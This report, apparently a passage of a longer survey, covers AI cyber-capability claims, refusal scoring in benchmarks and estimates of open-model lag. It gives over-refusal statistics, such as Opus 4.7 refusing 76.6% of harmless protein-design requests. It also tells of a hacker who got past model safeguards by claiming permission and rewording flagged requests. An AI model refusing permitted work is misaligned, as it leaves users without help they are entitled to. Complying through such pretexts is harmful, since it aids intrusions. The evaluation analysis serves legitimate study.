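Semgrep says its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method, but its search was much smaller. If a model has a 10% chance of spotting a bug on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. Semgrep also did not run Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show how often Mythos would have succeeded with the same file and prompt.

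Models also struggled with the whole-file task in a more controlled experiment. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right files for six bugs linked to Mythos, with tools for reading and searching the code. Each model made three attempts at each bug, and 6 of the 54 attempts found the target. GPT-5.5 made five of the six finds, including the FreeBSD bug on all three attempts. No model found the OpenBSD bug. Kimi K2 missed the FreeBSD bug on all three attempts, although it had flagged the isolated function in all of AISLE's runs. The sixth find came from a model listed as Claude Opus 4.7, but its identifier is dated May 2025, so it was probably the much older Opus 4.

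### AISLE's case for the system

Fort was criticized for isolating the function, but he reasonably replies that a good harness does this anyway. Anthropic's own search ranked files and assigned them one by one. If ordinary software can break a codebase into small pieces and cheap models can inspect each piece, a defender may not need the most capable model. On this view, the model matters less than the surrounding system that chooses the code, checks the findings and discards false alarms.

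Fort then built such a system. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, makes a second request to look for bugs, and puts each finding through several rounds of review. Fort ran it with six models on the full 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD bug. They found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b had previously failed on the repaired function every time. With the scanner, it passed all three times but missed the real bug once, so it lost a little sensitivity and gained a lot of specificity.

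This is good evidence that small models can find the FreeBSD bug without being told which function contains it. But Fort designed the scanner after the bug was public, and he tuned its prompts for the common class of flaws that the bug belongs to. He gives no result for the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug.

The scanner also left many findings for people to check. Fort ran it on about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files, and hundreds of findings survived its own review. With the help of coding assistants, he examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. Fort considers this a manageable amount of review for an entire kernel. He spent less than $100 on model use for the whole project.

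An independent rerun shows how quickly false alarms build up. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD bug at first. In repeat scans of the file containing the bug, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, while GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. The first Gemma run had produced 30 findings that passed the scanner's checks. The blogger read them all and found one real defect, which was not the FreeBSD bug. An added stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 findings to 5. When the blogger fed it the FreeBSD finding in five separate trials, it kept the finding every time.

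The case is weaker for the OpenBSD bug, because the successes without AISLE's hint mostly came from large commercial models. Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, writes on the blog of the internet registry APNIC (2026) that he ran his own harness on the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug but did not prove it, and Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash with some manual steering. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security firm Vidoc reproduced the bug with Opus 4.6 in all three runs but never with GPT-5.4.

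A test can therefore reasonably start from an isolated function if the harness chose that function, but it would also have to count false alarms on all the other code the harness passes to the model. AISLE's first test supplied only the function that contained the bug, and a person had chosen that function.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so it gains if buyers believe the model matters less. Semgrep's results made Mythos look harder to match, but it advised combining AI models with conventional software that first selects suspicious code, which suits a company that makes a code scanner.

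### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The evidence that Mythos has a lead is clearer for building exploits than for finding bugs. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These figures measure each model's distance from a trend line, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5.

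Anthropic's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which AISLE's and Semgrep's tests did not measure. Mythos Preview's lead may have been short-lived, however. According to Crosley's *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported by September that an open-weight model had succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

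Epoch AI had no bug-finding benchmark that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. These were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in this area lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. If so, a test that measures only sensitivity would miss most of that advantage.

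The best-known evidence against a large lead comes from curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes a report that someone with access to Mythos produced for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, one to be an ordinary bug, and three to be false positives. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing".

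But Mythos examined curl after AISLE's product and other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same copy of the code from before those fixes. Stenberg also cautions that curl is only one project and that Mythos may do better elsewhere. Still, Mythos had not found every remaining bug. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that twelve more confirmed curl vulnerabilities were awaiting publication by June.

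A later benchmark shows how hard it is to separate Mythos's performance from the effect of its harness. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one kind of flaw, which lets one user reach another user's data. Mythos found 20 of 144 known cases, a sensitivity of 13.9%, and 14 of the other 16 model configurations did better. But Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method than the others. Another model's sensitivity varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, so Mythos's low score may be due more to the product than to the model.

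### How the claim spread

In his original summary, Fort wrote that small models had "recovered much of the same analysis" once he had isolated the relevant code. Others repeated the finding without that condition. On 13 April, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) that AISLE had managed to "replicate the vulnerabilities" with older, cheaper models. He distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them but didn't mention the isolated functions or the false alarms on repaired code. A reader raised both points in the comments that evening.

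Schneier (2026) cited AISLE's work in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* to support the view that it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were. A month after the announcement, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that AISLE had "reproduced Anthropic's published results". Those results included working exploits, which AISLE had not tried to build, and a search through whole codebases.

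The Decoder reported the failures on repaired code, but its headline said the Mythos myth "crumbles as small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs". The article relied on two studies, and Vidoc's used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open.

In June, after the export order had cut off access to Mythos 5, Fort went further and claimed that AISLE's product matched Mythos at finding zero-days. He cited public credits for discovered flaws. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD, and AISLE had five to Anthropic's one in an April release of the encryption library OpenSSL. Maintainers had confirmed these flaws, so they are better evidence of real discoveries than a test on a known bug. But the tally compares AISLE's whole system with only the public part of Anthropic's work, and it doesn't show how much either company spent or how much code it searched.

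## How refusals were scored when outsiders tested Fable 5

Several organisations that publish independent rankings of AI models tried to test Fable 5 around its release in June 2026. Because of its filters, the model gave no answer to many science and security questions, or Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Each organisation had to decide how to score those questions. On one science test, that decision moved Fable 5 from second place to ninety-fourth.

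### What the testers received

When Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt, what happened next depended on how the tester had connected to Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs would credit Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

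Most testers used the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. There, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. The tester could either turn on a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8 or mark the task as failed. Two careful testers could therefore give "Fable 5" the same questions, but one would measure the combined performance of two models while the other measured Fable 5 alone, with refusals counted as failures.

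Anthropic initially hid a safeguard that limited the model's usefulness for developing rival frontier models. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company made these interventions visible, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised its system card to match. The change matters for testing because testers need to see a refusal to decide how to score it.

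Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to expose its private questions on those terms and published no verified score.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

A simple formula shows how refusals enter a score:

score = (1 − r) × a + r × f

Here r is the share of tasks the model refuses, a is its accuracy on the tasks it answers, and f is the fallback's accuracy on the refused tasks. If the tester counts refusals as failures, f is zero.

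Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). This combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and The Batch reports that Fable 5 scored 55.56% by that rule. The difference of 37.62 percentage points is r × f, the share of all questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly.

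Estimating how many questions Fable 5 refused requires an assumption about their difficulty. If they were as easy as the rest, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as Fable 5 did on the others, then each model answered 93.18% of its questions correctly. The share Fable 5 refused would then be 1 − 55.56/93.18, or about 40%, which is 80 questions.

Suppose instead that the refused questions were harder and Opus 4.8 got only 88% of them right. Then r rises to 42.7%, and Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered rises to 97%. Because no accuracy can exceed 100%, Fable 5 must have refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, however hard the refused ones were.

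The two scores are much weaker evidence of how Fable 5 itself would have done on those questions. Without the filters, its total could in principle have been anywhere from 55.56% to 100%, depending on how it did on the refused questions. Testing Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber filters, might have helped narrow that range, but outside benchmarkers had no access to it.

On harder tests, the assumption of equal difficulty can be badly wrong. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports on the model's September successor and gives the number of refused tasks. On SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (the upkeep of online services), a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks, or 74.4%. The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% when assisted tasks counted as failures. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while the assisted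 runs solved 32 of 195 (16%). Applying the GPQA shortcut to the two scores would give a refusal rate of 53%, well below the actual 74.4%. The assisted tasks may have been harder, the fallback models may have been worse at them, or switching models partway through may have spoiled the work.

### Fable 5 against GPT-5.5

The choice of rule for scoring refusals greatly changed the ranking on GPQA Diamond. On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks built with more than 250 industry experts, it determined whether Fable 5 looked level with its main rival, GPT-5.5. Testers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so the models also had different harnesses.

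According to The Batch, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through them. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Over all tasks, including those that Opus 4.8 finished, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%. If the testers had counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 would have scored about 14.8%. A commentator could therefore use this one experiment to report that Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by one, two or about nine percentage points.

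The smaller gaps mean little, since one percentage point is about one task on a later version of the benchmark, which has 122 tasks and a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Fable 5's runs passed 17.6% of the tasks on which Opus 4.8 took over. With a refusal share of 35%, the formula gives a combined score of 21.0%, one point below the reported 22.0%. The formula gives 22.0% only if the share is about 15%, so the testers may not have used the same definition of a refused task throughout.

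The tasks that Fable 5 refused were apparently no harder than the rest, at least for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have passed roughly 24% of the refused ones. The lower pass rate after a switch is therefore probably due to Opus 4.8, which scored 15.8% in the comparison on untouched tasks. So 22.8% is a reasonable estimate of what Fable 5 would have scored with its filters off, which supports the claim that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were about level on this test.

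The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a single score that combined Fable 5's answers with those of its fallback model, Opus 4.8. The firm ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and labelled the result as using the fallback. Opus 4.8 was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, whereas Anthropic had said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, since a benchmark full of science questions triggers the filters more often than ordinary use does. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in a test of office-type work. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on that exam, and counting the refusals as failures would have lowered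 its score by at most nine points.

A composite index also dilutes the effect of refusals. Artificial Analysis gives GPQA a weight of 6% in the version of its index released a week later. A 38-point swing on GPQA, like the one Vals AI found, would move that index by only 2.3 points. Vals AI's composite fell from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals were counted as failures. An official who saw only the composite would hardly notice that the public version of the model was close to unusable for some kinds of science.

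| Model and test | Tasks refused or passed on | Score with fallback | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | about 40% (estimated) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | 22.0% | 14.8% (calculated) |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.6% | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 74.4% | 22.90% | 10.69% |

These scores can also change without any change to the model. When Fable 5 returned in July with its new cyber classifier, the data company Mercor retested it on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a score of 54.8%, roughly 10 points below the June result, and attributes the drop to the classifier's false alarms. Fable 5 still ranked first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on its own.

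### Refusals in biology

Fable 5 was an extreme case, but other models also refuse many ordinary biology requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured this on 19 models in May 2026 in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in groups of three that differed mainly in the target. One request might involve a harmless human protein, the next a protein from a dangerous bacterium, and the third a toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents. They sent each request to each model five times, with the same neutral instructions, and used a panel of other AI models to classify the replies.

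Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless requests, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused none. If Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 could each complete 80% of the harmless requests, a tester who counted refusals as failures would score Opus 4.7 at about 19% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 80%.

Open-weight models can also lose points for refusing, and one of them, Kimi K2.6, refused the most. The testers reached it through a hosted service, however, and someone who downloads it can try to remove the refusals.

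*RefusalBench* tests the service customers use, which may include filters outside the model. Of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 received the same reason code, for safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model, though they can't tell from outside where each refusal arose. They also found half of the 18 frontier models often hedged on the riskiest requests while still giving some help. Scoring each task as either refused or answered misses these partial replies. The benchmark did not check whether answers were correct, so it gives values for r but not for a.

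LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* separates the two layers more directly. LatchBio had specialists write 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, and ran them on 16 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 refused 44% of the routine tasks. An API filter blocked 40% before the model could respond, and the model itself declined only 4% after working on the request, or about one in fifteen of the tasks that reached it. OpenAI could remove most of these refusals for a government test by switching off the filter, but a tester with an ordinary account would record the model as failing at least 44% of routine biology tasks.

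Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the tasks that concealed a hazard, apparently because the routine tasks contained more alarming words, such as "pathogen". A low score caused by refusals is therefore poor evidence that a model withholds its dangerous knowledge.

Later models also stopped partway through tasks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. Counting such a task as refused ignores the work the model had already done, while counting it as answered treats the interruption as a wrong answer.

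*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, measuring what they know, how well they resist pressure to help, and how usable their harmful answers are. It scores a blank reply as a wrong answer on the knowledge test and as a successful refusal on the resistance test. A filter that silently drops requests therefore makes a model look both less capable and safer.

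Counting blank replies as wrong could lower knowledge scores enough to reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right, compared with 84.6% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 84.7% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If about 7% of Opus 4.8's replies were blank, its accuracy on the questions it answered would equal DeepSeek's. Blanks are a plausible explanation for its lower score because it returned nothing in 78.6% of the turns on the resistance test, although the knowledge questions were much less provocative.

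For harmful answers, Jin and colleagues multiply the share of requests a model complies with by the average severity of its answers, which is the refusal formula with f set to zero. Opus 4.8 scores 63.93, so it looks safer than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scores 69.60. But of the 18% of requests Opus 4.8 didn't comply with, 17% got blank replies and only 1% got written refusals. When Jin and colleagues stop counting blanks as refusals and assume the missing answers would have been as severe as the others, Opus 4.8's score rises to 77.18, above GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The absolute scores should be treated with caution because the AI judge rated harmful answers about 18 points more severe than human experts did.

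### Did refusals make Kimi K2.5 look equal?

The same uncertainty affects the finding in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) that Moonshot AI's open-weight model had dual-use capabilities (useful for both legitimate and harmful work) similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites the evaluation to argue that open-weight models are now very useful to hackers. He adds that Kimi was competitive on structured cyber tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

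Uren does not say whether the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards or how they scored refusals, so it is unclear whether refusals lowered those models' scores. If refusals were counted as failures and lowered the scores, the capability gap between the closed models and Kimi was wider than the results suggest.

For cyber tasks, the effect may have been small. Uren describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. An evaluator who presented tasks in a similar way would have had few of them refused.

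Biology could be very different. Opus 4.5 refused 75% of all requests in *RefusalBench* and every request in the riskiest group. If the Kimi evaluators had asked for comparable work through the ordinary API, Opus 4.5 could hardly have scored close to any capable model. Multiple-choice questions would avoid much of this problem. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 article from the research group FAR.AI, used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger filters and treated the results as a rough measure of the models' knowledge. Similar scores on such questions would show similar knowledge, but not which model gives more help with a dangerous request.

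### Two defensible rules

One way to handle refusals is to score the product as users get it, with the safeguards on. When Fable 5 refuses, evaluators score what the user receives instead, which is Opus 4.8's answer in Claude Code and no answer through the API without fallback. This resembles intention-to-treat analysis in drug trials, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stopped taking the drug. This method suits a hospital choosing a research assistant, or an official asking what a new product lets the public do today.

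The result applies to one product on one date, as Mercor's 10-point drop shows. It also depends on how hard the tester tries. Uren's hacker reworded the few requests the models flagged, which worked every time, so a tester who gives up at the first refusal will underestimate what a persistent attacker can get.

The alternative is to switch the safeguards off, as Anthropic did when it ran Mythos 5 on CyberGym. The resulting score helps officials judge what would happen if the filters failed or someone stole the weights. It is also the right score for estimating how many months an open-weight model trails the frontier, because that estimate concerns what developers have learned to build. The Batch objects that such a score describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. That is a good objection to putting the score in a buyer's guide, but it has little force when officials are worried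 that the public might one day gain access to that version.

The two rules can give different answers about the same pair of models. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when safeguards are off, and performs comparably when they are on. A regulator asking whether the release gave ordinary users more hacking ability could reasonably cite the scores with safeguards, while someone planning for stolen weights should use the scores without them.

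A comparison that mixes the rules is much harder to defend as a measure of ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks when the non-profit SaferAI tested it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its refusal rate, r, is therefore zero on those tasks, and the scoring rule doesn't affect its score. Counting refusals as failures then lowers only the guarded model's score, so the open-weight model appears to catch up. The mixed comparison is legitimate for estimating what an open release would add to the products people can already use.

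Some testers leave out the refused tasks and report accuracy on the rest, as in the 22.8% for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam. This estimates the unfiltered model's accuracy well only if the refused tasks resemble the others. GPT-5.5's results suggest that they did on Agents' Last Exam, but this is less likely in a test of dangerous capabilities. Filters target the most dangerous requests, so dropping the refused tasks can remove the ones that an official wanted to know about.

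## DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro, with test scores that put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those American models were about two months old. A week later CAISI announced that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests.

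### The tests DeepSeek chose

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with three closed American models and two Chinese open-weight ones on 22 tests of knowledge, maths, coding, long documents and tool use. None of the tests measures hacking. V4 Pro came first on three, all of them sets of programming or maths problems.

Even on this selection, V4 Pro was slightly behind. It beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests with scores for both models and lost on the other 13. Against GPT-5.4 it won 6, lost 10 and tied 1. CAISI interpreted these results as a two-month lag. DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning. On a coding test that DeepSeek built from its own engineers' work, V4 Pro solved 67% of the tasks, while Opus 4.5, which was five months older, solved 70%. The test had only 30 tasks, so each score has a margin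 of error of about 17 points.

Some of DeepSeek's tests were too easy to separate the models. On HMMT maths contest problems, GPT-5.4 scored 97.7% and V4 Pro 95.2%. On Apex, a much harder set, the scores were 54.1% and 38.3%. A reader who counts wins and near-ties would give both results the same weight.

DeepSeek also controlled some of the settings. It gave V4 Pro a special maths prompt "to elicit deeper reasoning" and ran its own models' coding tests in an in-house harness. It says it re-ran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the long-document tests to make the settings uniform, but it doesn't say it did so for the coding tests. It left some entries blank because rivals' services were too busy or failed to respond.

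### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026) committed beforehand to a set of benchmarks covering five domains, so it could not drop a test on which V4 Pro did well. The table leaves out GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that CAISI also tested.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (imputed) | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
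| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Combined score** | | **800 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **1260 ± 28** |

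CAISI calculated the combined score with an approach inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five domains equally and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

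Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability as an Elo score, a scale borrowed from chess on which 400 points usually mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. (CAISI's chart describes 200 points as a threefold increase, a rounded figure that would give 12.5.)

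This does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 14 times as many tasks. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 61% chance.

The percentages in the table imply much smaller ratios. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about five times V4 Pro's on the cyber test and no higher on PUMaC. The ratios normally shrink somewhat, because a benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither solves. But the formula also gives each model a single ability level for all subjects, and V4 Pro is closer to the leaders in some subjects than in others.

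To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitted trend lines. It does not explain the final conversion, but GPT-5, the model it calls similar to V4 Pro, came out 8.5 months earlier. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margin of 28 points on V4 Pro's score would then equal about half a month. A different choice of tests could easily have a larger effect. If it raised V4 Pro's score by 100 points, the lag would shrink by almost two months.

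CAISI's statistical method is also open to doubt. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard estimation tools were designed for human testing. AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's analysis covers only 35 models. Its draft guidance, as ExecutiveGov summarises it, advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty and not to stretch results beyond their intended scope. CAISI gives margins of error for the Elo scores but not for its estimate of an eight-month gap.

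Data from Epoch AI show how much a lag in months can depend on the comparator. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's general index of AI capability. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, both well within the margin of error for Kimi K2.6. The lag is more than eight months if Kimi K2.6 is matched to GPT-5, and five if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro.

A lag of this kind is also backward-looking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, distinguishes it from the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones. Defenders need the forward-looking figure to know how long they have to prepare, but nobody can measure it until an open model catches up.

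### Three tests behind most of the gap

V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and natural sciences. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute its low combined score to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The weighting of the tests helps explain this, because cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table, and software engineering has two, including PortBench. If each domain counted equally, these three tests would carry half the weight among the nine V4 Pro took, while each maths test would carry a fifteenth.

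The gap could still be real. The maths tests can barely separate these models, since all three score at least 92%. A difference should appear on harder tests.

DeepSeek's comparison omits FrontierScience and the three maths tests, even though V4 Pro did at least as well as Opus 4.6 on all four, so DeepSeek did not simply pick the tests that suited its model. The results fit a model that is close to the frontier on science and maths questions but further behind on long software tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, a difference that neither "two months" nor "eight months" conveys.

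CAISI chose the whole suite of tests beforehand, but the chart it used to compare with DeepSeek's results shows, according to its caption, tests "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". A reader who looks only at that chart will not see the tests on which V4 Pro kept up.

Test settings also had some effect on the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, whereas CAISI measured 74% and 79%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. Those settings seem to have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's, although the two scores in DeepSeek's report may have come from different harnesses.

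Brand and Lambert object that CAISI's simple harness doesn't elicit any model's best performance. They want each model tested in the harness it works best in, with prompts written for it. It is unclear whether this would narrow the gap. Brand believes open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

### One cyber benchmark, partly estimated

The cyber score is the figure in CAISI's evaluation most relevant to a policy on dangerous capabilities, but it is also one of the least well supported. It comes from a single benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. In each, the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set.

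CAISI does not say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted. With a simple random sample of 50, a score of 32% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Accounting for the difficulty of each challenge could reduce that margin, but only if the statistical model fits V4 Pro well. If CAISI's estimate also drew on V4 Pro's ability in other domains, the cyber score is not fully independent evidence of its hacking ability.

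The test could understate the cyber gap. CAISI set a budget of one million weighted tokens per challenge, and AISI has found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. Refusals could also have lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but CAISI does not say whether either model refused any challenges or how it scored refusals.

Even a precise score on capture-the-flag puzzles wouldn't measure whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a large codebase or carry an attack through a company's network. The suite also doesn't test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond measure scientific reasoning, which is relevant to such work but far from sufficient for it. The eight-month lag therefore mostly describes general ability.

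### Private tests and leaked answers

PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests how well models can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI has promised a fuller description but not yet provided one, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound or whether the scoring favours a particular style of answer.

The argument for keeping tests private is that developers cannot train on them. *How far behind are open models?* offers some support. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private tests. The team suspects that open-model developers filter out test data less thoroughly or tune their models to the tests. Lambert had argued in April on Interconnects that Chinese developers probably focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American developers do, because they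 want to look close behind. He added that it would be naive to explain their results by overfitting alone.

But private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the models' scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. Closed developers may also have an advantage on ARC-AGI-2 that is harder to rule out, because its "semi-private" questions pass through their own services whenever someone tests their models, giving them more opportunity to see the questions.

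CAISI names only ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench as held-out tests. It drew the challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond from an existing Arizona State University platform, so solutions may have been in any model's training data, though some coverage also counts that benchmark as private.

Brand and Lambert also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. This probably matters little. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, both about six points above CAISI's figures, so the gap between the two models hardly changes.

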